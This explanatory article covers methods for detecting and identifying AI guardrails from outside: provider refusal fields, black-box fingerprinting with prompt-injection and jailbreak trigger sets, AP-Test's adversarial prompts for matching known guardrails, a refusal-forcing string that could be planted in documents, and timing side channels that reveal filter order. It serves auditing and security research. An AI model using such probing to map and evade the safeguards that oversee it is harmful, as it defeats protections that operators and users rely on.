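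A guardrail can also detect a problem and fail to stop it. OpenAI issues safety alerts for agents, with error types such as potentially unintended access to data. Each alert has a field called `request_paused`, which records whether the system registered a block. OpenAI cautions that this "does not confirm that response execution stopped", so an auditor who counted every such alert as a successful block could overestimate the protection. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the alert also omits the description of the reason, so an auditor has less to check it against.

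If Anthropic's fallback can't run because the substitute model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the customer receives the original refusal instead of an answer. A field called `recommended_model` may suggest a model to try directly, which shows that a fallback was due but didn't happen. The field doesn't show what the service would do if a classifier broke down.

### How the evidence disappears before it reaches the user

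Applications usually don't show these fields to their users. As recently as May 2026, Anthropic supplied no message to display after a classifier's refusal and told developers to write their own. The response now includes an explanation that an application can show, but developers can still replace it.

Suppose a provider reports the same `cyber` refusal to three applications. One displays "Sorry, I can't help with that," another displays "Something went wrong," and the third displays nothing. The first message looks like a model refusal and the second like a technical fault. Users then have to infer what happened from indirect signs such as timing or repeated wording.

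Developers can preserve the distinction. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate values for generation stopped by a guardrail policy, content filtered by safety mechanisms, and a refusal by a streaming classifier. An application could pass these on, or at least store them with each conversation. Users can also ask the provider. If a block seems mistaken, OpenAI asks them to send the exact safety message, the product, the time and the request ID. The ID should help support staff find the request, even if the application has hidden everything else.

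The company itself can miss refusals if its monitoring counts only error codes, because a refusal returned with HTTP 200 counts as a success. Anthropic also marks a refused request as "succeeded" in batch processing, where a customer submits many requests together. In another invented example, if 60 of 1,000 requests end in refusals and the company retries 45 of them successfully on another model, 15 users get no answer while the dashboard shows an error rate of zero.

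Anthropic recommends recording each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, then setting an alert for the gap between the two counts. Later turns that go straight to the fallback model need a separate label. Otherwise they raise the count of fallback answers without a new refusal, which could hide requests that never got an answer.

Even professional testers have had to search logs to find out which model wrote an answer. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the change in a separate log event, so evaluators couldn't identify the model from the answers alone. The distinction can greatly affect a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave Fable 5 93.18 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions when it included Opus 4.8's fallback answers, and 55.56 percent when it counted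 every refusal as a failure.

### Test inputs that force a refusal

A tester needs known blocks to learn how an application displays them. For a time, Anthropic let developers trigger a refusal by sending a special string of characters as a prompt. It documented the string in September 2025 as a way to test how their software handled refusals. The prompt contained nothing harmful, and the refusal had a known cause.

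Someone outside the company that built a chatbot based on Claude, with black-box access to it, could also have entered the string that forced a refusal and seen what the application displayed. If the chatbot later displayed the same message for a real question, that would have been some evidence of a classifier refusal, though an application might use one message for several kinds of failure. A forced refusal couldn't show how accurately the classifier judged real content.

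Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an attacker could abuse the string by hiding it in a document, support ticket or tool output that an application would later pass to Claude. The refusal could then recur on every turn until the application removed the string from the conversation. The string could also reveal that an application was using Claude, which might help an attacker choose a method. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026, and Anthropic's documentation from that month no longer included the string.

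Testers can still obtain known examples of guardrail activations. A company with API access can collect responses that have a named refusal category, then check what its own application showed the user in each case. A company that configures its own guardrail can forbid a harmless topic, such as gardening, and ask about it. The main model would have no reason to refuse a question about roses, so a refusal is unlikely to have come from the model. The guardrail may not catch every question, so the company still needs to confirm each block in its logs.

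## How can activation be inferred when nothing is reported?

If an application hides the provider's fields and error codes, a tester can still look for a guardrail by comparing how the system behaves on harmless requests with how it behaves on requests that a guardrail would probably block. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) develops this into a method that needs only black-box access. The tester doesn't have to know which model or guardrail the system uses, or whether it has a guardrail at all.

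They designed the method for security researchers who imitate attackers to find a system's weaknesses, but an auditor faces the same problem.

### From forty prompts to a fingerprint

Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary from the security company that did the research with Lancaster University, divides the method into four stages.

The tester first establishes a baseline with ten harmless prompts that vary in subject and style. The tester then sends three sets of ten malicious prompts, each set designed to test for a different kind of guardrail. One set contains prompt injections (text that tries to override the system's instructions), one contains jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model ignore its safety training) and one contains toxic language. These prompts have to activate a guardrail without making the main model refuse, because otherwise the tester may mistake the model's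 refusals for a guardrail's blocks.

Next, the tester turns every response into a list of features:

- HTTP features include the status code, the headers (labelled lines of technical information that come with a response) and the structure of the response body.
- Lexical features include explicit statements that the system has blocked something, and sentences that recur in several replies.
- Timing features are the total response time and the estimated time per token.

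In the third stage, the tester uses a statistical test to check whether any feature differs between responses to the harmless prompts and responses to the trigger prompts. The direction of the difference also matters, because more error codes in response to trigger prompts suggest a guardrail, while a guardrail would be a hard way to explain fewer.

Finally, the tester records the features that changed together as the guardrail's fingerprint and compares later refusals with it.

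Suppose someone tests a travel company's chatbot with ten harmless prompts and ten trigger prompts. These results are invented, and the last column gives p-values, which the next part explains.

| Feature | Harmless prompts | Trigger prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Status code other than 200 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 |
| An unfamiliar header | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| The sentence "Sorry, I can only help with travel" | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.0007 |
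| Response time | Spread evenly from 2 to 6 seconds | 8 under 1 second, 2 at about 4 seconds | 0.002 |

The repeated sentence and the fast responses suggest a guardrail. The status code doesn't help identify one, and the header may have appeared because a different server handled three of the requests. If the repeated sentence and the fast responses occurred in the same eight replies, a later refusal that returns a success code and that exact sentence in under a second probably came from the guardrail. A refusal that took three seconds and discussed the details of the request probably came from the model.

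A single feature, such as a status code, can also serve as a fingerprint. API7 documents a gateway, software that passes requests between an application and an AI service, which can check requests before forwarding them. On routes that use the provider's own format, the gateway blocks a request by returning HTTP 422 without contacting the model. Web services also return 422 for requests with invalid contents, but a formatting mistake is a less likely explanation if harmless baseline prompts in the same format return 200.

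### Could the difference be chance?

Fisher's exact test is for features that a reply either has or lacks, such as the repeated sentence. It gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the type of prompt made no difference.

In the example, 8 of the 20 replies contain the sentence. If the type of prompt made no difference, any 8 of the 20 would be equally likely to contain it. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 replies from 20, and in only 45 of them do all 8 come from the trigger group:

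45 ÷ 125,970 = 0.00036

All 8 could also have fallen in the harmless group, which would be just as lopsided. The two-sided test counts both possibilities and gives a p-value of about 0.0007, or roughly 1 in 1,400.

Response times need a different test because they vary continuously. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the fraction of responses in each group that have arrived by each moment. Its statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between the two fractions:

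*D* = max over all times *t* of |*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₂(*t*)|

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the fraction of trigger responses that arrived by time *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) is the same fraction for harmless responses. After one second, 80 percent of the trigger responses and none of the harmless ones have arrived, so *D* is 0.8. With ten responses in each group, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. The test doesn't assume that response times follow a bell curve, which helps because a system with a guardrail may produce separate clusters of fast blocks and slow answers.

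Testing many features raises the risk of a false finding. If a tester checks 12 unrelated features in a system with no guardrail and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, the chance of at least one false finding is about 46 percent. The simplest correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. For the repeated sentence, 0.0007 × 12 is about 0.009, which is still strong evidence. For the response time, the corrected value is 0.025.

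A q-value is a less severe correction that controls the expected proportion of flukes among the findings the tester accepts. If the tester accepts every feature with a q-value below 0.05, on average no more than about 5 percent of the accepted features should be flukes. In the common Benjamini-Hochberg method, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If a later result in the ranking ends up with a smaller value than an earlier one, the earlier one takes that value too. The repeated sentence ranks first, so its q-value is still about 0.009. The response time ranks second, so its q-value is about 0.012 rather than 0.025.

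Hackett and Garraghan report q-values below 0.001 for the difference between harmless and malicious interactions. The difference in the example is too small to reach that level, but if all ten trigger replies had contained the repeated sentence, its q-value would have been about 0.0001.

The number of tests should include everything the tester tried. Checking 12 features for each of the three malicious sets makes 36 tests, and the simple correction would raise the value for the repeated sentence from 0.009 to about 0.026. If the tester sends all the harmless prompts in the morning and all the trigger prompts in the afternoon, a server that is busier in the afternoon could produce a very small p-value without any guardrail. Mixing the prompts in random order avoids this. It also helps the tester notice if the provider starts restricting the account because of the malicious prompts, since harmless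 requests would then begin to fail too.

Even a tiny q-value shows only that the two groups of replies differ, and a guardrail is one of several possible causes. A model with no guardrail might refuse eight of the ten trigger prompts with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," which would give the same counts and p-value as in the example. The case for a guardrail therefore depends heavily on choosing trigger prompts that the model would otherwise answer, and on testing the method on systems known to have no guardrail.

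Timing is particularly easy to misread. In some systems it clearly separates the layers. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), for example, took about half a second to block an input and 10 to 15 seconds to let one through. But Mindgard found that malicious prompts sometimes led unprotected models to write shorter replies, which caused false alarms. HTTP and lexical features were the most reliable, and timing worked better as supporting evidence.

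### How well did it work?

The researchers combined nine guardrails with six blocking patterns, which are ways for a system to respond when its guardrail blocks something. They tested each combination with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 162 configurations. As a control, they tested the models without an added guardrail.

With 40 prompts per run, the method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and produced no false positives in the controls. With HTTP features alone, detection accuracy fell to 67 percent, because some blocking patterns did not visibly change the status code, headers or structure. A language model used to classify the replies by whether a guardrail was present reached 86 percent, but it also produced false positives in 33 percent of the controls.

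The method recovered the expected fingerprint for all six blocking patterns. The researchers then used the fingerprints to classify responses to 100 new prompts as guardrail blocks or model refusals. The average F1 was 98 percent, and the separation was perfect for five of the nine guardrails. If that average weights the guardrails equally, the other four averaged about 95 or 96 percent. An F1 of 96 percent could mean, for example, missing 4 of a guardrail's 50 blocks with no false alarms.

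Comparing the three malicious sets also showed roughly what each guardrail detected. If the fingerprint appears in response to toxic prompts but not to prompt injections, the guardrail probably covers toxicity and may not cover injections. The results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions, except that one classifier described as detecting prompt injection also responded weakly to jailbreaks. Mindgard attributes this to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, which seems plausible because jailbreaks often include instructions to disregard earlier ones.

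These results are impressive for 40 prompts. The figure for individual refusals is more useful to an auditor, because it's possible to know that a system has a guardrail without knowing which component refused a particular request.

### How much do the 162 configurations prove?

The 162 configurations share components, so perfect detection across them is weaker evidence than it would be across 162 independent systems. With independent systems, it would rule out a missed-detection rate above 1.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. But replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini, for example, can't change the reply to a request that the guardrail blocks at the input, so three configurations that differ only in their model may be close to one test repeated three times.

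It may be fairer to count guardrails. Nine successes out of nine are compatible, at the same confidence level, with missing up to 28 percent of other guardrails. Even this figure assumes the nine are a random sample of the guardrails companies use, which seems unlikely.

The evidence on false alarms is thinner still. One control for each model would make three controls, and the 33 percent for the language-model judge would then be one false alarm in three. If there were only three, the 95 percent upper bound on the method's true false-alarm rate is:

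1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

So a method that wrongly reported a guardrail in 63 percent of unprotected systems would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all three controls. Three controls are also too few to show that the method raises fewer false alarms than the language-model judge, because the method's zero in three and the judge's one in three could easily come from the same underlying rate.

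Another problem with the controls is that all three models are available as hosted services, so their providers' own filters may have acted during the tests, as Anthropic's did when Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mindgard used different prompts, which may not have triggered that filter. If they had, "guardrail present" would have been the correct verdict, but the study would have counted it as a false alarm. A model that the researchers hosted themselves would be a cleaner control.

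The detection rate depends just as much on which blocking patterns the experiment includes. Detection from HTTP features alone was 67 percent, as expected if four of the six patterns changed the HTTP response and two didn't. With three visible patterns and three hidden ones, the same guardrails and method would have given about 50 percent. The figure therefore reflects the experiment's mix of patterns more than the behaviour of deployed systems. To find out how often HTTP features reveal a guardrail in practice, researchers would need to sample real products and have their operators confirm what had happened.

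Ten trigger prompts per category is also a small number if a guardrail catches only some of them. In the travel example, with 12 features and the simple correction, a repeated sentence would have to appear in at least 7 of the 10 trigger replies to be significant at the 5 percent level. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised prompts. A tester who sent ten prompts like those would see about three blocks, which gives a p-value of 0.21 before any correction. With 100 prompts of each kind, 30 blocks against none would give a p-value below one in a billion. Combining several features or several malicious sets can help, but testing a guardrail that misses many prompts may still require more of them.

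Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it works in AI security testing and its summary presents the method as an improvement to that work. This is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but an independent replication on live products whose blocking behaviour the researchers didn't set up would add much more than testing another hundred similar configurations.

### Blocks that look like ordinary refusals

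The method works only if blocks differ observably from model refusals. An operator can remove many of the differences, either to hide the guardrail or to make the product more pleasant to use. It could return the same status code and headers every time, have a language model write a new refusal for each blocked request, and send it after a normal delay. A tester would then find no repeated sentence or sudden change in speed.

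Some guardrails can be hard to detect from replies even though they aren't designed to be hidden. *ChannelGuard* (2026) gives examples from systems in which several language models work together. When its guardrail blocked a prompt injection at the input, the user received a fixed refusal and the system didn't call the model. When it blocked planted content that the system was reading from its memory, a model still wrote the reply. In one case Qwen answered that the question rested on a false premise, and in another Llama replied that it couldn't verify the premise. Both are sensible answers that a model could have given without a guardrail, so an observer who saw only these replies would have little reason to suspect one. Knowing what the fixed refusal looks like wouldn't help the observer detect the memory block either, because the same guardrail produces a different kind of reply at each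 point.

If the method finds nothing, the system may have no guardrail, its guardrail may not have activated, or its activations may look like ordinary replies. A tester who sent only images would have found no trace of the text-only guardrails that Zhang and colleagues used. API7's documentation describes two less obvious cases. Its gateway relays binary data in real-time sessions without a guardrail checking the content. And on routes that use the provider's own format, its built-in guardrail for personal data can't insert masked text into the request, so the gateway forwards the personal data unchanged if masking is the only action the customer has chosen. A tester who saw no effect in these cases could conclude that the guardrail hadn't intervened, but not that the customer hadn't installed one.

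Fingerprints can also go out of date. A developer can easily reword a canned reply, and later blocks would then not match the old text. Loosening the match to allow for small changes would bring back the risk of counting similar model refusals as blocks. An outsider can instead keep the exact match and repeat the 40 prompts from time to time to check that known triggers still produce the recorded fingerprint.

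A research summary from Lantern (2026) gives some evidence on how stable blocking is. It describes tests of five Chinese chatbots, run from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan over six days in February 2025. Each chatbot blocked content in the same way, and with the same message format, in all three places. In five rounds of measurement, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input every time, but blocks on the output were far less consistent.

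That difference makes sense because the user's question stays the same across attempts, while the model's answer may change. A tester can usually confirm an input block by resending the prompt. An output block may not recur even if the first observation was correct, so it is worth trying several more times before discarding that observation. But six days is too short to show how long a fingerprint lasts.

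### Which guardrail is it?

A fingerprint doesn't show which guardrail product a company has installed, because companies can write their own canned replies whichever guardrail they use. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AP-Test, which checks whether a particular known guardrail is present.

AP-Test identifies a guardrail by the mistakes peculiar to it. The tester obtains a copy of a candidate guardrail, such as WildGuard, and searches for harmless prompts that the candidate wrongly classifies as unsafe. Each prompt is a simple question preceded by a short string of text, which a program adjusts until the candidate flags the prompt. The program also penalises strings that a separate safety classifier rates as risky, so that other guardrails and the main model should accept the finished prompt. If a deployed system refuses many of these prompts,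 it probably uses the candidate guardrail.

If the tester uses prompts that the main model should answer, they don't need to work out from the wording or timing of each refusal whether it came from the guardrail or the model. Yang and colleagues found almost the same results for input guardrails whether the main model was Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o.

AP-Test has separate procedures for guardrails at the two main locations, the model's input and its output. In the input test, the tester sends the prompts directly. An output guardrail checks only what the model writes, so in the output test the tester asks the system to repeat each prompt. If it does, the special text reaches the guardrail in the reply. The output test is less direct because it depends on how accurately the model copies the prompt.

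The tester then calculates a match score. Let *c* be the fraction of the special prompts that the candidate refuses when the tester runs it alone, and *r* the fraction that the deployed system refuses. With the settings in the main experiments:

match score = (min(*r*, *c*) ÷ *c*)²

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. Suppose the candidate alone refuses 80 percent of the prompts. If the system refuses 60 percent, the score is (0.60 ÷ 0.80)² = 0.56, and the tester concludes the candidate is present. If the system refuses 50 percent, the score is 0.39, and the tester concludes it isn't. Because the ratio is squared, a system has to refuse about 71 percent as often as the candidate to count as a match.

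The researchers tested four candidates: WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. For each of the two main models they built 11 systems, ten with different guardrails and one with none. The input and output tests both gave the correct verdict for every candidate in every system. The gap in scores was often wide. For example, in the input test with Llama 3.1, the prompts made for WildGuard scored 1.00 on the system that used it and no more than 0.05 on the others.

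The output test had a smaller margin against false matches than the input test. The prompts for Llama Guard 2 scored 0.44 on a system that used Llama Guard 3, which is fairly close to a false match, compared with about 0.22 in the input test.

Real systems may have different guardrails at the input and the output, so the researchers also built 36 systems on Llama 3.1, covering every combination of five guardrails or none at each position. Both tests again had no errors.

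Further experiments showed how much this accuracy depends on prompts that only the candidate rejects. When the researchers dropped the penalty for risky-looking text, WildGuard refused 86 percent of the prompts made for Llama Guard 3, while Llama Guard 3 itself refused 98 percent. The formula above gives a score of about 0.77, so the test would have reported Llama Guard 3 in a system that had only WildGuard. Leaving out the simple questions also made the prompts less specific, with three other guardrails refusing between 78 and 98 percent of them, compared with at most 4 percent when the questions were included.

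The formula also can't penalise a system for refusing too much, because min(*r*, *c*) never exceeds *c*. A system that refused everything would score 1 for every candidate. A system with a simple filter against garbled text might too, if the special strings looked garbled enough. A careful tester would therefore send harmless prompts with similar but unoptimised strings, and try the prompts designed for several candidates. A system that matches every candidate is probably rejecting the prompts for some other reason.

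A match identifies a family of guardrails, not an exact version. Two Aegis guardrails, built by further training the original Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the input prompts for Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues count these as correct because they aimed to detect a guardrail or anything derived from it. This suits an owner who suspects that someone is using their guardrail without permission, which is one of the uses the paper suggests. It is less helpful to a tester who wants to know whether a developer has quietly modified the guardrail it claims to run, since the modified version might still match.

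The larger restriction is that the tester needs a copy of the candidate guardrail to construct the prompts. All four candidates are openly available, and three belong to the same family. Yang and colleagues argue that many developers start from open guardrails, and note that Llama Guard 3 had more than 335,000 downloads in March 2025. But they excluded rule-based filters and external moderation systems, and they call identifying a fully proprietary guardrail a separate, harder problem. Their experiments did not cover Anthropic's classifiers or Azure's built-in filters. For systems like those, low scores on all four candidates would rule out only those four and their close relatives. Hackett and Garraghan's method could still detect a guardrail in such a system, but not identify it.

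## What can response time show?

How long a refusal takes depends on how much work the system did before sending it. If a guardrail blocks a request at the input, the model never runs and the refusal can arrive almost at once. If the guardrail blocks a finished answer, the refusal comes only after the model has generated the whole answer. Timing can therefore suggest where in the system a refusal came from. Hackett and Garraghan also use it as one of three kinds of signal for detecting a guardrail.

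### What to measure

*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines the usual measurements of response time, though it is a working draft and not an agreed standard.

- Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token of the reply.
- Total time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token.
- Time per visible token is the total time divided by the number of tokens the user receives. Gaikwad defines a similar measure that divides by the number of output tokens. The word "visible" matters here because the model may have written text that a guardrail withheld.

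If a system doesn't stream, all the tokens arrive together, so the time to first token equals the total time. Some streaming systems send an empty first token before any text. The testing tool in NVIDIA's *Metrics* ignores these empty tokens, but other tools may count them, so a tester needs to treat them the same way in every reply.

Streaming offers another clue. A model writes its text token by token, while a canned reply can arrive in one piece. This clue isn't very reliable, because networks sometimes bundle several tokens into one packet, which makes ordinary text arrive in bursts too.

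### A worked example

Suppose a guardrail takes 0.1 seconds to check a text. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first token and writes 50 tokens a second. The system doesn't stream, and its canned reply is 12 tokens long. The guardrail checks only the request in the first three rows of this invented example, and also checks the finished answer in the last row.

| What happens | Total time | Visible tokens | Time per visible token |
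|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The guardrail blocks the request | 0.1 s | 12 | 8 ms |
| The model refuses | 0.1 + 0.4 + 30 ÷ 50 = 1.1 s | 30 | 37 ms |
| The model answers | 0.1 + 0.4 + 400 ÷ 50 = 8.5 s | 400 | 21 ms |
| The guardrail blocks a 400-token answer | 8.5 + 0.1 = 8.6 s | 12 | 717 ms |

The input block is easy to recognise from its total time. At 50 tokens a second, the model would need 0.24 seconds just to write 12 tokens, so it can't have written a reply that arrived in 0.1 seconds.

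Total time alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, which differ by only a tenth of a second. But the time per visible token is more than 30 times as high when the guardrail has withheld the answer, because the user received only 12 tokens after waiting for the model to generate 400.

A high time per visible token isn't enough evidence by itself, because any very short reply has one. A one-token answer takes 0.52 seconds, or 520 milliseconds per visible token, so it's better to compare replies of the same length. The model would take 0.74 seconds to write a 12-token reply of its own. The block took 7.86 seconds longer, enough time to generate about 393 hidden tokens.

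This calculation depends on the model writing at a fairly steady speed. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, found that the time per token is roughly constant. They tested how much an outsider can learn from this by having models sort texts into categories and explain their choices. The explanations tended to be longer for some categories than for others, so a reply's length hinted at the category. Their method identified GPT-4o's choice 86.9 percent of the time from exact token counts, and 74.7 percent of the time from only response times measured over the internet. Real timings are noisier than those in the example, but they contain much of the same information.

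### Finding the filters in DALL·E

In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used response times to work out the order of the safety filters in two older OpenAI image generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Image generators suit this method because making an image can take more than ten seconds, so a rejection before the image is made arrives much sooner than one after it.

The researchers tested DALL·E 2 with 25 words that it always rejected and a variant of each that it also rejected. They alternated between each word and its variant, repeated each pair five times and took the median response time for each. The system rejected all the original words within 0.25 seconds and took longer to reject all the variants. The researchers concluded that a simple list of forbidden words caught the originals and a slower filter caught the variants. The paper gives the total as 100 requests,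 which doesn't match 25 pairs with five repeats, but the response times of the two groups didn't overlap, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

The DALL·E 3 experiment was larger, with 3,329 requests in 27 languages. Most rejections came within 5 seconds, but they rose slightly again at around 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a successful image. This suggested that a filter was checking finished images. DALL·E 3's fastest rejection took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2, possibly because DALL·E 3 used a language model to rewrite each prompt before the text filter checked it. DALL·E 3 also sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the same one, which fits this explanation because a language model may rewrite a prompt differently each time.

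From the timings, earlier research and OpenAI's own documents, Villa and colleagues inferred four stages for DALL·E 3:

1. The language model that rewrites the prompt can refuse it.
2. A text filter checks the rewritten prompt.
3. Another filter compares a numerical representation of the prompt with known harmful content.
4. An image filter checks the result.

They concluded that DALL·E 2 had the last three stages but no rewriting. The timings are better evidence for the order of the stages than for how each filter worked, because a late rejection shows only that something acted late.

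Villa and colleagues could partly check this because, when a user asked for an image, ChatGPT's interface sent the browser the rewritten prompt and a signal that the rewriting had finished, without displaying them. The researchers could therefore time the rewriting and the image generation separately. Across 362 harmless requests, a boundary at 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with an F1 of 0.99. This figure may be slightly too high because they chose the boundary and scored it on the same requests.

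They then compared the arrival times of 40 error messages with the boundary. Every message about exceeding the rate limit arrived before 4.8 seconds, and the timing of the content policy messages was also consistent with an early text filter. Every message about an unspecified issue with generating the image arrived after the boundary, and the researchers attributed these to the image filter. That is plausible, but a technical fault during image generation could have produced the same message at the same time, and they couldn't rule this out without access to the system's internals.

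Villa and colleagues also argue that response times aren't useful in systems where every filter acts after the model has finished. That seems right for working out the order of the filters, but a tester could still notice a long wait followed by a very short reply, as in the last row of the worked example.

### A careful audit of something else

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to find out which providers cache prompts. If a new prompt begins the same way as a cached one, the model reuses the stored work and the first token arrives sooner. When customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. The study wasn't about guardrails, but it is a good example of how to draw conclusions from timing.

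The researchers compared response times under two procedures. In the first, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then timed the response to the same prompt or to one with the same first 95 percent. In the second, they timed the response to a completely new random prompt. Their null hypothesis was that the provider didn't cache prompts, in which case both procedures should produce the same distribution of times.

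The researchers limited each reply to one token so that differences in reply length couldn't affect the result. They collected 250 timings from each procedure in random order and used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check only whether cached prompts were faster. They reported caching only if the p-value was below one in 100 million, and they lowered that threshold further when they ran several versions of a test.

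A tester with ten timings of each kind, as in the travel example, couldn't meet that standard. Even if every response in one group were faster than every response in the other, the one-sided p-value would be 1 in 184,756. The tester would need at least 15 timings in each group, and many more if the groups overlapped.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They found caching at 8 of them, and 7 of those shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, they found that customers in the same organisation shared a cache but different organisations did not. This matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had documented, which is good evidence that the method works.

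DeepSeek's responses included a count of cached tokens, which confirmed that the researchers had triggered its cache, but the timings showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.75). Without that count, the audit would have missed the cache. A guardrail can likewise activate without measurably affecting timing.

The audit also shows why it's easier to detect a mechanism than to classify a single response. For Claude 3 Haiku, the p-value in the first test was about 10⁻²⁰, which is overwhelming evidence of caching. But the average precision for identifying individual cached responses, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.84, and it was around 0.8 for most of the providers with caching. The fastest responses were nearly always cached, and the errors came mainly from the overlap between cached and uncached response times. An auditor of guardrails could likewise classify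 only the very fast and very slow refusals and leave the rest undecided.

### Could a fast refusal come from a cache?

Caching can also explain a fast refusal. If a tester sends the same trigger prompt ten times, the later replies may arrive sooner because the provider has cached the prompt, even if the system has no guardrail. Starting each prompt with different text prevents this, because the cache works only when the beginnings match. The tester should add similar text to the harmless prompts too, in case it affects the guardrail. The provider may still cache the application's hidden instructions, but that should speed up replies to both groups equally.

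Prompt caching saves time only on reading the prompt, and the model still has to write its reply. In the worked example, even an instant first token wouldn't let the model write 12 tokens in 0.1 seconds. Caching also saves little time on short prompts. When Gu and colleagues shortened their prompts towards zero, they could recognise cached responses no better than chance. Prompt caching therefore doesn't easily explain a refusal that arrives faster than the model can write, though some applications store whole replies and reuse them for similar questions.

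### Other causes of fast and slow replies

| Cause | Effect on timing | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | A longer wait and slower writing | Mix harmless and trigger requests in random order |
| Batching, where a server processes several requests together | The writing speed varies | Repeat each prompt and compare medians and spread |
| Network delay | Added time, and tokens that arrive in bursts | Test from one place, and use the server's own timings if available |
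| Reply length | More tokens take more time | Compare replies of the same length |
| Hidden reasoning | A long wait before a short reply | Turn reasoning off or check the reported token count |
| Automatic retries | A failed attempt adds to the total | Turn retries off or record each attempt |

Server load can greatly affect response time. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a model on a single graphics processor and increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The server's total output tripled, but the model wrote each reply at roughly half the speed. At the average timings they observed, a reply could contain about 1,500 tokens after 45 seconds under the lighter load, but only about 600 under the heavier one.

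In the worked example, halving the writing speed would lengthen the model's refusal from 1.1 to 1.7 seconds and its full answer from 8.5 to 16.5 seconds. An input block might still take about 0.1 seconds. A tester who had been using 1.1 seconds to identify model refusals would need to measure them again, but could still recognise input blocks.

A company with API access can reduce some of this variation by renting dedicated capacity. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times generally rose with the length of the reply, and that dedicated capacity made them vary less but cost more. Network delay can sometimes be excluded too, because more than half of the APIs that Gu and colleagues tested reported the server's own timing, often in undocumented headers. For GPT-4o mini, using the server's timing raised the average precision from 0.79 to 0.86.

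An average response time can hide a split between fast and slow replies. Suppose a tester repeats a prompt and a guardrail catches it half the time, so that half the replies take 0.1 seconds and half take 8.5. The mean is 4.3 seconds, although no reply took close to 4.3 seconds. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends publishing percentiles, such as the times within which 50, 90 and 99 percent of replies arrive.

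Another useful measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In this example it is about 0.98, which is very high for repeats of one prompt. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) sends the same prompt repeatedly within a short period and uses this measure to look for services that switch between models. A high value, or times that fall into separate clusters, can mean that requests are taking different routes through the system. But according to the paper, load, routing and network conditions also affect timing, which makes it difficult to attribute the variation to one cause.

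Hidden reasoning is the hardest of these causes to rule out. Before replying, many models now write reasoning that the user doesn't see. In the worked example, a model that reasoned for 393 tokens and then wrote a 12-token refusal would take 0.5 + 405 ÷ 50 = 8.6 seconds. If a guardrail blocked a 400-token answer instead, the response would take exactly as long and the user would see the same amount of text.

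The amount of reasoning can also vary between requests under the same settings. Barazandeh and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject a sample, so its visible answers were always short. With reasoning enabled, some answers used no reasoning tokens and others used more than 400. Every answer that used more than 400 took more than 2.1 seconds to arrive. A tester who can't turn reasoning off or see how many tokens the model used can't reliably tell long reasoning from a withheld answer.

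A very fast refusal is stronger evidence of a guardrail than a very slow one, because many things can slow a model down but few can make it write faster than its normal speed.

### Hiding the signal

An operator may want to hide these differences, because they also help attackers work out which filter stopped them. Villa and colleagues explain why the simplest method, adding a random delay to every refusal, fails against repeated requests. Suppose the system in the worked example adds between 0 and 5 seconds. A single refusal after 3 seconds could then be an input block or a model refusal. Over many repeats, though, the fastest input block will take close to 0.1 seconds, while the model's 30-token refusal can never take less than 1.1 seconds.

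Villa and colleagues propose delaying each rejection until a time picked at random from the distribution of successful response times. With DALL·E 3, most rejections came within 5 seconds and successful images could take 15 seconds, so some users would wait an extra ten seconds for a rejection. They say this would make rejections statistically indistinguishable from successes. That seems too strong for late filters, because the system can't send a rejection before the filter has made its decision. If the chosen time is 11 seconds and the image filter finishes at 12.5, the rejection will still be late. To remove that difference, the operator would have to delay successful replies as well.

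An operator can add much less delay if the aim is only to hide whether the guardrail or the model refused. In the worked example, delaying an input block by one second would make it take as long as the model's refusal. The blocked 400-token answer would still stand out because it takes 8.6 seconds, unless the operator made every refusal that slow.

Villa and colleagues also suggest storing recent rejections and returning them immediately if someone repeats a rejected prompt. This would save computing time and disrupt tests that rely on repetition, because every repeat would be fast whichever filter first rejected the prompt. The stored rejections would expire, so a mistaken block wouldn't last indefinitely.

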